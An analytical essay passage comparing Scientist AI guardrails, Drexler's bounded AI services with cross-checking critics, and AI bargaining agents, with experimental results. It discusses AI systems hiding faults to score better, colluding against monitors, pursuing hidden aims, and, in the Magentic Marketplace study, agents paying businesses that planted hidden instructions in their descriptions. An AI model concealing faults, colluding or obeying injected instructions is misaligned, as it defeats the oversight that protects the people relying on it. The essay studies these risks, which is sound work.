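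Finally, separate code determines whether to release the answer. This guardrail uses the predictor to estimate how likely a specified harm would be with and without the answer's release. It compares the two estimates in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. An answer that raised the probability of a riot from one in 1,000 to one in 100 would raise the log-odds by about 2.3. If the increase reaches a limit that people have set, the code withholds the answer.

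The guardrail relies on silence being the safe choice. That is reasonable for a question about making a pathogen, but not for a flood warning, and Bengio and colleagues accept that such cases need separate analysis. People also have to decide what counts as harm. Bengio and colleagues concede that a definition of harm robust to strong optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself, but argue that a guardrail can work with a less perfect one.

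The same code deals with forecasts that change the result. It looks for a figure that the predictor would still give after accounting for its publication. In the factory example it would find 20% and 95%, and could follow a written rule to publish the less harmful one. For the traffic jam, where no such figure exists, it could publish the figure with the smallest error. The choice between 20% and 95% may decide whether the factory survives, so whoever writes the rule has some power over the outcome, though other people can read the rule and object to it.

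### Training that ignores the effects of answers

The central requirement is consequence invariance, which means that training must never reward, penalise or select a predictor because of what happens, or might happen, when people use its answers. Developers may train it to predict the consequences of publishing a forecast, but they must not favour a version because publishing its forecasts led to better results. They also must not choose between saved versions by which made fewer errors after release, because that could favour a predictor like the one in the factory example, which reduces its errors by ruining the factory.

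The formal definition of consequence-invariance involves relabelling possible futures so that some outcomes swap places, while the past and all the starting probabilities stay the same. A training process is consequence-invariant if it treats a predictor and its relabelled counterpart in the same way. A process that favoured one outcome over an equally probable one would fail this test, because it would behave differently once the two were swapped.

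Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a marker that moves one step left or right along a line. Within limits, the published forecast of the next step becomes its true probability, so a dishonest predictor could steer the marker while its forecasts stayed accurate. To bring the marker to position 5 from any starting point, the predictor would have to push right at both 3 and −3. Left and right are mirror images here, so a consequence-invariant predictor that pushes right at 3 must push left equally hard at −3, and so it cannot steer the marker to 5 from every starting point.

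It could still hold the marker at zero, which is its own mirror image. The protection covers only outcomes that some shuffle can exchange for others, and Bengio and colleagues do not work out how many real harms meet that condition. They also apply the requirement to the training process rather than to the finished predictor, and the predictor will make uneven errors while it learns. Outsiders could hardly verify that the requirement was met by questioning the system, so they would need to inspect how the developer trained it.

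Developers may add the observed results of past answers to later training data, provided they record them like any other observation. But a company that kept whichever version its customers liked best would be selecting predictors for their effect on people. Commercial developers do this routinely, so the requirement would constrain their business practices as well as their code.

### What the safety bound says

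Training starts from random settings and involves chance throughout, so even a good method might produce a bad predictor. Theorem 5.26 limits the probability of this. People first choose a harmful event, such as the system escaping human oversight, and decide how much extra risk of that event they will accept over the whole period of use, compared with a system that never answers. A predictor is dangerous if it would exceed that limit even behind the guardrail. The theorem states that, at every step of training,

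probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*.

Suppose we sort all possible predictors into bands by their training error, so that those in a band are about equally far from the honest posterior. *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training begins, with each predictor weighted by how likely the random starting settings are to produce it. *C* is the most by which training can multiply the dangerous share within a band. Bengio and colleagues write them with the subscripts "shell" and "bad".

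If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the probability of a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. If *C* were also a billion, the bound would be 1, which is useless. The overall probability cannot exceed *C* × *R* because the predictor is in some band at each step, and no band has a dangerous share greater than that. The theorem is therefore reassuring only to the extent that there are good reasons to think *R* and *C* are small.

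The argument that *R* is small applies to harms that require many errors. The guardrail uses the predictor's own estimates of harm, so a dangerous predictor has to underestimate the danger repeatedly, in a way that keeps one harmful course of events going. Bengio and colleagues imagine a mental-health chatbot that gradually harms 100 users, with 100 critical moments for each, so the guardrail would have to misjudge 10,000 messages. If 1% of the predictors in a band made any given error and the errors were independent, the share making all of them would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

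They present this number only as an illustration, and it would be a mistake to rely on it, because one false belief could cause all 10,000 errors. A predictor that did not classify emotional dependence on a chatbot as a harm would approve every message that encouraged it. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that such a systematic misunderstanding would be dangerous, and that their estimate of rarity can fail if harmful errors follow directions in which predictors vary easily. They argue that a misunderstanding broad enough to matter would conflict with other evidence and raise the training error. That is plausible for a concept that appears throughout the data, but less so for a new kind of harm that few people have described.

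The case for a small *C* rests on consequence invariance. To reliably find a rare predictor that coordinates its errors towards a disaster, training would need a signal that it was getting closer, and it has none. Training could still favour dangerous predictors by accident if they shared some feature with the predictors that learn well. Bengio and colleagues consider a large accidental effect unlikely, but they make its absence a separate requirement of the theorem rather than deriving it from consequence invariance.

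Nobody can currently compute *R* or *C* directly. Researchers could train many predictors from different random starts and search for dangerous ones among those with similar errors. Finding many would refute the claim that *R* is small, but the claim could still be false if they found none.

A simpler result in the same paper does not depend on the claim about *C*. With enough computing power, the predictor approaches the honest posterior, so if the posterior is safe behind the guardrail, the trained system eventually will be too. The predictor could still be dangerous before then. The result also requires the posterior to be safe over the whole period of use, which a limit on each answer does not ensure. If 1,000 answers each raised the odds of a disaster by 1% and the effects compounded, the odds would rise about 21,000-fold.

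### What the safety case excludes

The theorem addresses only the danger that the predictor itself develops hidden aims. Bengio and colleagues exclude deliberate misuse by people, and a predictor with no aims could still give its owner a large advantage over everyone else. They also exclude errors caused by too little data or computing power. The theorem's measure of harm depends on the posterior's predictions, so it does not count a hazard that the data give no reason to expect.

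The safety case also excludes agentic systems built on the predictor, and this exclusion matters most for the older dispute about tools. Scientist AI's predictor estimates probabilities and does not search for plans. If the council asked it to compare three ways of reducing pollution, the objections of Yudkowsky and Armstrong would have little force. But someone could write a program that had the predictor score a million plans and picked the highest scorer. Even if every answer were honest, that search would favour plans whose faults the predictor had missed, and plans that reduced pollution by sacrificing something nobody had thought to ask about.

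The paper also sets aside hostile questions, deliberately corrupted training data and the interaction of several predictors. LawZero announced the paper in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), where a senior director calls Scientist AI "the ideal solution for monitoring and guard-railing frontier AI systems". But a frontier agent trying to get past the guardrail could look for proposals that the predictor misjudges, and the paper leaves that kind of attack for later work.

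A network may also contain beliefs it never expresses in words. Researchers call the task of extracting them "eliciting latent knowledge". Bengio and colleagues say their design solves only part of this problem. The Explainer has to state the considerations behind an answer, and the training error rises if a chain of reasons does not support its conclusion. Bengio and colleagues argue that hidden reasoning would be dangerous only if it produced the coordinated errors that the theorem makes improbable, so this argument also depends on the unproven claims about *R* and *C*.

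### What researchers have built and tested

Bengio and colleagues provide a specification and an argument, but no working system. They say what marking claims must achieve but give no algorithm for it. They require a training objective whose only minimum is the Bayesian posterior, and a consequence-invariant process for reaching it, which they believe designers can construct. Approximating the posterior efficiently, with reliable estimates of uncertainty, remains a problem for future research. The predictor must also learn only from data with the claims marked, so it cannot start from an existing language model. That would require a great deal of new training, which adds to the worry that Scientist AI will come too late.

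The July paper reports no experiments of its own. It proposes checking whether a predictor distinguishes "X is true" from "someone said X", and whether its answers stay the same when researchers paraphrase or translate a question. It also suggests fine-tuning an existing language model on marked data, which would provide some evidence about the approach at a much lower cost. In late November 2026, LawZero's research page listed no experiment on a trained Scientist AI predictor, but it also omitted the July paper, so it may have been out of date.

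*Latent Coherence* (October 2026) tests whether the probabilities that frontier language models give are consistent in the way the factory calculation requires. The models have to infer an unstated intermediate possibility, such as the loss of the main customer, from evidence in the question. Earlier studies found that language models break simpler rules, including the rule that two things cannot be more likely to happen together than either is alone. Current models do not have Scientist AI's training, so a failure would not refute the design. It would matter to anyone who used such a model as a substitute, because the answer would depend on how the user broke up the question. A model could also pass the test and still be wrong, since false probabilities can be consistent with each other.

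## The case for many bounded AI services in place of one ruler

Scientist AI would only answer questions, but a country that wants a new power grid also needs somebody to plan and build it. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early writing on nanotechnology, argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that AI could do almost all of this work far better than human experts with no single system in charge. He calls this arrangement comprehensive AI services.

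### What a service is

In his 2018 talk of the same name, Drexler describes a service as something a person wants done "in bounded time with bounded resources". His standard example is translation. To translate a chemistry textbook or a novel very well, a program would need to know a lot about chemistry, history and human motives. It could know more about these subjects than any person and still do nothing but translate.

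The services are comprehensive because they include the development of new services. Someone who needs a service that doesn't exist can have the development service build it, so the whole collection is as general as a single all-purpose AI. Drexler doesn't object to some services being agents, such as self-driving cars, but he rejects the assumption that very capable AI must be one agent with lasting aims of its own.

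He argues in part that learning and competence are separate. We call a child intelligent for what she can learn and a senior expert intelligent for what she can do. Developers can train a model, freeze it and put copies to work, so a system can design grids without changing itself as it works. Much AI research also consists of bounded tasks, so AI could speed up the improvement of AI without any system improving itself.

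In a later essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler points out that animals evolved to survive, whereas developers select AI models for how well they do tasks. A model that spent time and computing power protecting itself or gathering resources would do its task less efficiently, so developers would choose another.

This is a better argument against open-ended ambition than against cheating. A system that has to deliver a substation by June would gain little from an army, but it might score better by concealing a cracked insulator. Drexler accepts that such failures are a risk and relies on other systems to catch them.

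### Designing a power grid

Suppose a country wants to close its coal plants within 20 years without causing winter blackouts. If it gave the whole job to a single AI agent, the agent would decide how reliable the power supply must be, which valleys get pylons, which risks to mention and how thoroughly to check its own work. An agent with an aim of its own could pursue it through any of these decisions, and nobody else would review them separately.

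Drexler would divide the job much as large organisations already do. His 2019 report describes the design stage in detail, and *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025) sets out four roles for the whole project: proposing, choosing, executing and overseeing.

The first task is to establish what people want. One system discusses the grid with officials and residents in ordinary language, and another turns their wishes into technical requirements, such as the peak demand the grid must meet. A model trained to predict what people approve of adds requirements that nobody thought to mention, such as not running a line across a cemetery. Officials can correct the list before design begins, so they decide what counts as a reliable grid.

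Several systems then compete to meet the requirements. Each generates designs, simulates them and scores the results. Other systems look for faults, and developers reward them for finding real ones. One of these might simulate two weeks of frost without wind, and another might check whether anyone can supply enough electrical transformers.

People choose among the designs that survive. Drexler does not want the systems to reduce cost, blackouts and disruption to a single score, because that would settle how much each one matters. They should discard a plan only if another is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one, which economists call the Pareto criterion. Suppose the critics leave three plans:

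| Plan | Cost | Blackouts per year | Households displaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | £40 billion | 3 hours | 2,000 |
| B | £50 billion | 1 hour | 500 |
| C | £52 billion | 2 hours | 900 |

The systems can discard C, since B is better on all three counts. Choosing between A and B requires deciding how much it is worth spending to let 1,500 households stay where they are and to avoid two hours of blackouts. Here the government makes that judgement, which a single agent would make itself.

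However, the criterion protects only what somebody has measured. Scott Alexander's *Book Review* of the 2019 report raises a related concern from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, that AI will be better at raising clicks or profits than at vaguer aims such as giving users something of real value. The beauty of a valley may never appear in the table because it is harder to count than money or blackouts.

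Once the government has chosen a plan, separate systems carry out the parts. One buys transformers, another plans the route through one valley, and a third schedules the construction crews. Each has its own budget, deadline and permissions, so the system that buys transformers cannot move a pylon or raise its own budget. Monitoring systems compare the work with the plan and report to people, who can revise it. Drexler thinks this removes most of the difficulty of getting AI to accept correction, because every sensible plan includes steps for changing the plan.

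The AI systems still have some discretion, because the government cannot choose a design that none of them proposed. A working grid also has to balance supply and demand faster than any official could. Drexler expects AI to control fast, tactical decisions of this kind, as it already does in missile defence and financial trading. He argues that strategy is different, because people have time to compare options and can approve rapid responses in advance. American planners, for example, have revised their nuclear strategy over decades, even though it provides for an immediate counterstrike.

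### From projects to rival states

*Framework for a Hypercapable World* applies the same thinking to relations between states. Drexler treats intelligence as a resource that increases "implementation capacity", the ability to design, produce, deploy and adapt complex systems. He argues that if this capacity makes the world vastly richer, states will have less reason to gamble on dominating one another.

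The argument assumes logarithmic utility, under which every doubling of wealth is equally valuable. Suppose a state has half of the world's resources and the total grows a thousandfold. If the state keeps its half, its gain is ln 1,000, or about 6.9. If it seizes control and takes 90%, its gain is ln 1,800, or about 7.5. If a failed attempt would leave it no richer than it is today, the attempt is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above about 92% (6.9/7.5). Drexler argues that no state could justifiably be confident of winning an AI race, given how little each knows about the others' secret work and about the pace of research.

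The calculation weakens one motive for creating a ruling AI, but it covers only wealth. A state may want 90% instead of half because its rival could spend the other half on weapons. Drexler recognises this, and his answer depends on defensive systems and on states being able to verify what their rivals are doing.

### Whether one agent would do the job better

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), the AI researcher Richard Ngo poses a dilemma for Drexler: a very powerful service is hard to make safe, but weak services are hard to combine into something that can compete with a single agent.

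Ngo doubts that many complex tasks divide neatly. Writing his criticism, for example, required him to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went, and he cannot see how separate services would share that work. Developers could let training find the best division, since learned structures often outperform designed ones, but people might then have no idea what each part did, and the checks between the parts would mean little. Ngo also expects different services to need many of the same abilities, so merging them would be efficient.

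Alexander raises a related doubt about tasks with few precedents, such as planning a defence against nuclear attack. A system could not learn these from past examples and would need something like common sense. He also wonders whether a system that chooses what to read and whom to consult will eventually outperform one that does not.

Drexler answers part of this in *The Open Agency Model* (2023), which recommends "open agencies" for consequential tasks in place of a single opaque agent. He stresses that the model describes roles and relationships, and that dividing the labour does not require dividing the competence. The same general AI model could criticise a grid design in one session and schedule crews in another. This fits how AI has developed since 2019, with companies training broad models and adapting them to particular uses. Ngo was therefore right to doubt that services would remain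 narrow, but a system with broad abilities can still be restricted in what it is permitted to do.

Ngo's harder case is the system that assigns work to all the others. On the grid project, it would need to understand the whole plan and follow it for 20 years, so it would look much like the agent Drexler wanted to avoid. Ngo guesses that Drexler would divide this job too, and that they would then disagree about how much performance is lost by dividing it. For a grid, the loss is probably small, because governments already require separate designs, contracts and inspections. It would be larger for a company defending its network against an attack that changes every minute. Drexler says the open-agency model suits long projects that combine many skills better than work in which one person makes fast decisions.

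### Owners who want an agent that makes money

Even if services can do everything an agent can, some people will prefer an agent that earns them money without supervision. Ngo expects companies to remove people once they no longer improve the results. If a chief executive cannot improve the strategy that one AI recommends or the way another carries it out, the company gains nothing by paying her. It may then combine the systems and give the combined system an unlimited goal such as "maximise shareholder value". Ngo reports that Drexler agrees this is dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threats.

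Drexler's 2019 report also says that agents with open-ended aims, such as "money-maximizers", pose particularly difficult problems. An owner could instead set a bounded task, such as raising profits this quarter lawfully and within a fixed budget. But if the same system receives a similar task every quarter and keeps its records, it can plan for the long term, so the limit on each task does little to constrain it.

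Drexler argues more generally that senior decision-makers will want to keep their authority. If an AI can make excellent decisions, it can also offer them excellent options, so they gain little by giving up the choice. This is convincing for a president or chief executive who enjoys power, but much less so for shareholders, who already leave strategy to somebody else and may not mind if that becomes an AI. Alexander thinks the greater effectiveness of agents will create pressure to build them, and says he does not understand why Drexler disagrees.

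Drexler thinks advanced services would make a powerful autonomous agent easier to build, and that someone will probably build one unless others actively prevent it. He hopes services will come first and help people defend themselves. The order of events is therefore crucial, but bounded services do nothing by themselves to guarantee it.

### When the checkers fail together

Dividing a project among many systems does not protect people if the systems all fail in the same way or collude against them. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, which updates an argument from the 2019 report, lists conditions that make collusion easier, including a small number of systems, similar histories and aims, free communication, and repeated dealings in which each system can see what the others do. Collusion is also easier if it can succeed without every system taking part.

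Drexler proposes to reverse these conditions. In the grid project, a design system could hide a weakness only if no critic reported it, and any critic could earn its reward by doing so. The critics would have different training and information, could communicate only through limited channels, and would judge each design without remembering earlier ones. Drexler concludes that even untrustworthy systems can give trustworthy answers when arranged this way. He says that Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, urged him to publish the idea around 1990.

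The argument is strong when the systems differ. Suppose ten critics each have a 20% chance of missing a serious fault. If their errors are independent, all ten will miss it about once in 10 million cases. But suppose all ten are copies of one model, and there is a 5% chance that the fault is of a kind this model never detects. Even if every copy is honest, all ten will miss the fault at least 5% of the time, and adding another hundred copies would not lower that 5%.

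Shared models also make deliberate collusion easier. Copies that reason alike may each work out what the others would do, so they may cooperate even if they can't communicate. Drexler replies that a superintelligent system would realise that others had different knowledge and opposing roles, and would see collusion as risky. That reply assumes the systems are different enough to distrust each other, but ten copies of one model with different instructions may still share the same blind spots and hidden aims. Using critics from different developers, trained on different data, would be safer, but it would cost more and might be impossible if only a few companies could build good enough models.

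Preventing collusion also conflicts with supervising a long project. Monitoring systems without memory cannot easily bargain with one another, but they also cannot notice that a contractor has gradually lowered its standards over five years. People could keep the records outside these systems and decide what each one sees, but they would then need to guard against the systems passing messages to each other through those records.

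### Questions Drexler leaves open

In *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher who has read Drexler's work for more than a decade and largely admires it, lists several gaps in that work. He wants to know when people would choose agents even if powerful services were available, which effects of AI will arrive first, how the highly capable world Drexler describes might go badly wrong, at what points events could take different paths, and which actions could influence the outcome. Drexler touches on some of these questions, but they are not his main subject. Cotton-Barratt thinks Drexler mainly wants people to see how many designs are possible, and is not predicting what they will build or exactly prescribing it.

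Cotton-Barratt also asks about economic concentration, since only a few companies may be able to afford the largest models. A government might compare plans from ten systems, use ten more to criticise them and assign the construction to hundreds of others, all running on two firms' models. Even if every system stayed within its task and budget, either firm could raise its price, change its model or withdraw it halfway through the work.

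## The case for AI that structures markets and bargaining

In Drexler's power-grid project, AI systems drew up the plans, but the government decided how much it was worth spending to let 1,500 households stay in their homes. Supporters of market-structuring AI would rather leave that judgement to the households, who know what they would lose by moving and could name a price. Bargaining with so many people has usually been too slow and expensive to attempt, but AI agents might make it fast and cheap enough to try.

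### Coase's argument

The reasoning comes from Coase's *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960). Economists of the time usually asked how to restrain a factory whose smoke harmed its neighbours, and recommended a tax, a duty to pay damages or a ban. Coase objected that stopping the smoke harms the factory, so the choice is which party to let harm the other.

Coase imagined a cattle-raiser whose animals stray onto a neighbour's land and destroy crops worth $1 a ton. The first steer destroys 1 ton a year, the second another 2 and the third another 3. If the law makes the cattle-raiser pay for the damage, a third steer costs him an extra $3. If the law lets his cattle roam, the farmer will offer him up to $3 to keep only two steers, and he gives up that money if he keeps the third. Either way, he keeps the third steer only if it earns him more than $3 after his other costs, so the herd is the same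 size under either law.

Bargaining can also produce solutions that a simple rule would not. Suppose the farmer spends $10 to grow a crop worth $12, and the herd destroys $3 of it. If a court only awards damages, the cattle-raiser pays $3 and the farmer keeps planting, because he still earns $2 from the land. Both would gain if the cattle-raiser instead paid the farmer between $2 and $3 to leave the land unplanted.

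The Coase theorem holds that if rights are clear and bargaining costs nothing, the parties will reach the arrangement that produces the most value, whoever holds the rights at the start. Coase called costless bargaining very unrealistic. When transaction costs exceed the gains from a deal, the parties don't make one, and the initial legal assignment of rights determines the outcome.

Coase therefore wanted economists to compare imperfect arrangements, including regulation and doing nothing. He thought economists generally overrated regulation, but he expected it to do relatively well where smoke affects many people, because so many people can hardly bargain with a factory. Krier thinks AI could make bargaining the better option in such cases.

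### A price for every nuisance

The clean-air fee and the instant coalition of 10,000 residents that Krier describes both depend on agents with detailed knowledge of the people they represent. An agent would learn through long conversations that its user tolerates loud music on Saturdays but not on Sundays, or would share a car if doing so added less than ten minutes to her journey. Krier follows the economist Friedrich Hayek in arguing that no central planner could collect such knowledge.

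Prices could then replace many bans. In Krier's former neighbourhood in London, residents had the roads closed to cars at certain times, which annoyed taxi drivers and shopkeepers. With agents, a taxi driver could pay a fee to cut through. Krier would treat unhealthy food similarly. A sugar tax also falls on people whose diet costs the health service nothing. An insurer's agent could instead offer one customer a discount if she let her own agent discourage sugary purchases. A commenter on the website of the Cosmos Institute, which published the essay, pointed out that the insurer would then have access to her diet and exercise data.

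Krier proposes a second kind of negotiation for questions about what a community values, which he does not want to settle by price. Each person would have an equal vote, regardless of wealth. The state would remain as a "framework guarantor" that defines property rights, runs the courts and protects people from violence. He also leaves catastrophic dangers such as engineered pathogens to the state, because nobody can bargain with a person who wants to release one.

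However, the choice between a price and a vote will often decide the result. A developer who could afford to buy the consent of every homeowner on a street might still lose a vote among them. Krier says people should vote on matters such as the character of a neighbourhood, but he settles a dispute over an ugly building by price. Somebody has to decide which method applies, and people will press for the one they expect to favour them.

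### Who would use agents, and who would supply them

Shahidi and colleagues argue in *The Coasean Singularity?* that people will want agents for their results rather than for the experience of using them. People will use an agent if it makes better decisions than they would, or if it saves them a lot of effort and its decisions are about as good or only slightly worse. Shahidi and colleagues expect the first users to be in markets where people already hire intermediaries, such as housing and recruitment.

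They think an agent is better suited to selling a house than to buying one. A seller mainly wants a high price and a quick sale, but a buyer may care about the commute, the schools, room sizes and much else, and small errors in describing so many preferences can add up. Krier's scheme needs agents that are good at representing preferences like the buyer's, because what people want for their street is at least as complicated as what they want in a house.

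On the supply side, Shahidi and colleagues distinguish an agent that a shopper brings with her from a "bowling-shoe" agent, which a platform lends her for the visit. The platform's agent has better data about the platform's goods, but it may steer her towards whatever earns the platform most. Her own agent can compare several platforms if they give it access. David Rothschild of Microsoft expects shoppers' own agents to prevail, but in *Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good place* he warns that large platforms could restrict how agents communicate. Transaction costs would then stay high because the platforms profit from them. The firms that supply the agents may also gain power.

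Agents could also make old ideas in market design practical. In 1962, David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published a procedure that can match workers with employers. Each worker applies to her first choice. Each employer provisionally keeps the applicants it likes best and rejects the rest, who apply to their next choices. The process repeats until no rejected worker has anywhere left to apply. At the end, no worker and employer would both prefer each other to the matches they have, and workers do best by ranking jobs honestly. But a worker may have to rank thousands of jobs, and an agent that knew her tastes could write the ranking for her.

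Another design would protect people who need to ask sensitive questions. A job applicant may avoid asking about maternity leave because the question reveals something about her plans. If both sides commit their agents to asking every legally permitted question, an employer can't infer any one applicant's plans from a question about leave.

### Three homeowners and a developer

One of Krier's examples shows that good design cannot remove every obstacle to a deal. A developer needs the consent of every homeowner near a site, and one of them might hold out for an absurd price. Krier suggests that the homeowners form a voluntary bargaining club. Each owner privately tells the software the lowest price she would accept, the software makes the developer a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, and every owner receives the same price if the developer accepts. Krier argues that owners then do best by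 being honest, because exaggerating could prevent the deal and would not raise their own payment.

Suppose the developer values the site at 100, and three owners would accept 10, 20 and 40. They would accept 70 in total, so the deal would create a gain of 30 to share. But if all three must be paid the same price, each must get at least 40, because the third owner won't sell for less. The total would then be at least 120, which is more than the site is worth to the developer, so the deal fails.

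A common price does not make everyone honest either. The developer needs all three owners to sell, so the highest figure sets the price. If the developer valued the site at 200, the third owner could claim to need 60, and all three would receive 60. In an ordinary market, he would risk losing the sale to a cheaper seller.

The club could instead pay each owner the figure she names. That would cost only 70 if everyone were honest, but each owner would have a reason to ask for more. If the first asked for 35 instead of 10, the total would be 95 and the club would still pay her. If the second also asked for 35, the total would be 110 and the deal would fail, although all of them wanted it.

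Economists know how to make honesty each owner's best strategy. Under Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payments, each owner receives the highest price she could have asked for without preventing the deal. That price is the developer's value minus what the other two owners ask for.

| Owner | Least she or he would accept | Other two ask for | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 60 | 40 |
| Second | 20 | 50 | 50 |
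| Third | 40 | 30 | 70 |

The first owner receives 40 whether she says 10 or 39, so she gains nothing by exaggerating. If she says 41, the deal fails and she loses the 30 she would have gained. If she names less than her true minimum, she may have to sell below it when the others ask for a lot.

These payments total 160, but the site is worth only 100 to the developer. Even if he paid the full 100, somebody else would have to provide the other 60. He also has a reason to understate its value to him. To make honesty his best policy too, the club would have to charge him only the 70 that the owners ask for, leaving a gap of 90.

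Other payment rules can do better in some cases, but no rule solves the problem in general. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved this in 1983 for the simplest case, with one seller and one buyer. Each knows what the item is worth to himself but not to the other, and neither can be sure beforehand that a deal would benefit both. No rule can then guarantee all four of these conditions together: every worthwhile deal happens, both sides take part willingly, neither gains by lying, and no outsider has to put in money.

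This limit arises because each side has private information that it gains by hiding, so it would apply equally to agents that bargained instantly and for free. Agents might escape it if they could prove to one another what their owners really want, but an owner who expected her agent to do that would have a reason to mislead it.

Somebody therefore has to impose a rule or subsidise the deal, or some good deals will fail. A city could, for example, let a majority of owners bind the rest. If the developer offered 33 each, the first two owners would accept, and the third would have to take 7 less than his minimum.

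Krier proposes some rules of this kind. Owners who keep naming extreme prices would lose voting weight or pay an option fee, a regular charge equal to a percentage of the price they claim. If the fee were 5% a year, the third owner would pay an extra 1.5 a year for claiming 70 instead of 40. A coalition that blocked a project would also have to compensate those who would have gained from it. These rules would discourage bluffing, but a bluffer would not choose to join a club with them. An owner who truly loved his house would also pay more than an indifferent neighbour for the same right to refuse.

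The choice of AI agents can create a similar need for rules. *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare* illustrates this with an invented example in which two firms bargain over a contract. Each can use an expensive AI model or a cheap one, and the second firm can add a tool that looks up market prices and strengthens its position. If each follows its own interest, both choose cheap models, the second firm adds the tool, and each gets a payoff of 3.90. Both would do better with expensive models and no tool, getting 3.91 and 4.23. A platform that banned the tool would raise their joint payoff from 7.80 to 8.47, though the second firm would get slightly less than without the ban.

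### Experiments with trading agents

Experiments so far have mostly tested simpler deals, in which one buyer and one seller can agree without anyone else's consent. For *Project Deal* (2026), Anthropic recruited 69 of its employees in December 2025 to let AI agents trade their belongings. Each employee had $100 to spend. Anthropic's AI model, Claude, interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell. Agents based on Claude then posted offers, haggled and closed deals in ordinary language, and nobody could intervene once trading had begun. Afterwards, the employees met to exchange the goods.

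The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. The average fairness rating was close to 4 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant that a deal was fair to both sides. Of those asked, 46% said they would pay for such a service. One agent bought its principal a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. It had apparently learned his taste from a short interview, but not that he had this snowboard.

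Anthropic also ran the market three more times without exchanging the goods. In two of the four runs, everyone had an agent based on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. People with Opus completed about two more deals on average than people with Haiku. For the same item, sellers with Opus got $2.68 more and buyers with Opus paid $2.45 less, which are large differences given the median price of $12. A broken bicycle sold for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did, with the same buyer and seller both times. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect.

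People with the weaker agent hardly seemed to notice. The average fairness rating was 4.05 for deals made by Opus and 4.06 for deals made by Haiku. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku, a split that could easily be due to chance.

The participants were volunteers trading cheap goods with colleagues, and Anthropic sells the models it was testing. Anthropic acknowledges that the price differences might partly reflect Opus finding better opportunities. The more important limitation for Krier's purposes is that selling a bicycle affects almost nobody except the buyer and the seller. The experiment is good evidence that agents can haggle, but it provides little evidence about whether they could settle a dispute over smoke among thousands of people.

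Imas and Krishnan tested whether agents could organise a market for themselves. Each agent began with one good, needed another and could take one action per round. With barter, an agent that has apples and needs chickens must find another that has chickens and needs apples, or arrange a chain of swaps. Barter worked on a small scale, but with 8 to 12 agents fewer than half of the transactions succeeded. A central planner improved the results slightly. IOUs did not help much, and the agents never began to use them as money, even though the models identified this as sensible in conversation.

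When Imas and Krishnan provided an exchange where agents could make bids and offers in money, the success rate rose to 100%. With eight agents, the exchange received 23 messages and sent 23. Its advantage should grow with the size of the market, because 100 agents form 4,950 possible pairs, but each agent needs to deal only with the exchange. The test was very simple, and a real exchange would not work so smoothly. Still, the result gives some reason to doubt that useful institutions will emerge from bargaining agents without anyone designing them. Krier hopes for a good deal of order to emerge from the bottom up, although he accepts that his scheme needs a lot of infrastructure.

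Even a market with money and a search engine can go wrong. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Bansal, Hua and colleagues at Microsoft simulated markets with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses. In one, a customer might want a certain dish at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music, and her agent had to find a restaurant that offered all of this at the lowest price. Her benefit was the value of the meal, set at twice its average price, minus what she paid. If the restaurant had no live music, the meal counted as worthless and she lost what she paid.

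When the researchers gave each agent the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible result. Agents did worse when they had to search for themselves, and worse still when the search returned more results. In the restaurant market, increasing the list from 3 results to 100 reduced the customers' total benefit by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they found.

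All the models also strongly favoured the first offer they received, choosing it in 60% to 100% of cases and hardly ever choosing the third. Answering first was therefore worth 10 to 30 times as much as answering last. Bansal and colleagues warn that businesses in such a market would gain more from replying faster than from improving what they sell. Some simulated businesses cheated by claiming false awards or by hiding instructions to the agents in their own descriptions. GPT-4o and two small open models often paid these businesses, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never did.

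These models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may choose better. Bansal and colleagues suspect that their market design partly caused the poor results with long lists. A market could, for instance, hold back all offers until a deadline so that speed gives no advantage. Rothschild, who worked on the simulation, argues elsewhere that researchers should compare agents with the people they would replace rather than with an ideal shopper. That is fair, since few people would compare 300 restaurants either. But millions of agents built on one model might share the same bias, which would make their choices less varied than people's.

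### Who starts with which rights

Coase's conclusion that the herd stays the same size whoever has the right assumes that the parties' wealth does not affect what they would pay or accept. Krier agrees that it often does. Suppose a haulage firm would gain 120 a year from driving its lorries down a family's street. The family could afford at most 50 a year to keep the lorries out, but would want at least 200 to let them in. If the family has a right to clean air, the lorries stay away because the firm would not pay 200 to gain 120. If the firm has a right to use the street, the lorries come because the family cannot afford the 120 or more it would take to stop them. The law therefore determines whether the family breathes diesel fumes, even though bargaining costs nothing.

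Psychology can have a similar effect, because people tend to demand much more to give something up than they would pay to acquire it. Economists call this the endowment effect. Krier leaves open whether an agent should correct for this tendency or represent it faithfully.

He relies on democratic institutions to change existing rights. He admits that these institutions are now slow and often captured by special interests, but hopes agents could improve them by deliberating on citizens' behalf between elections. Existing law is a sensible place to start, since any other starting point would also need political approval. But easier bargaining makes rights more valuable, because their owners can sell them more easily. A firm that could sell its right to pollute to 10,000 residents would have more reason to lobby for that right.

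### Unequal wealth and unequal agents

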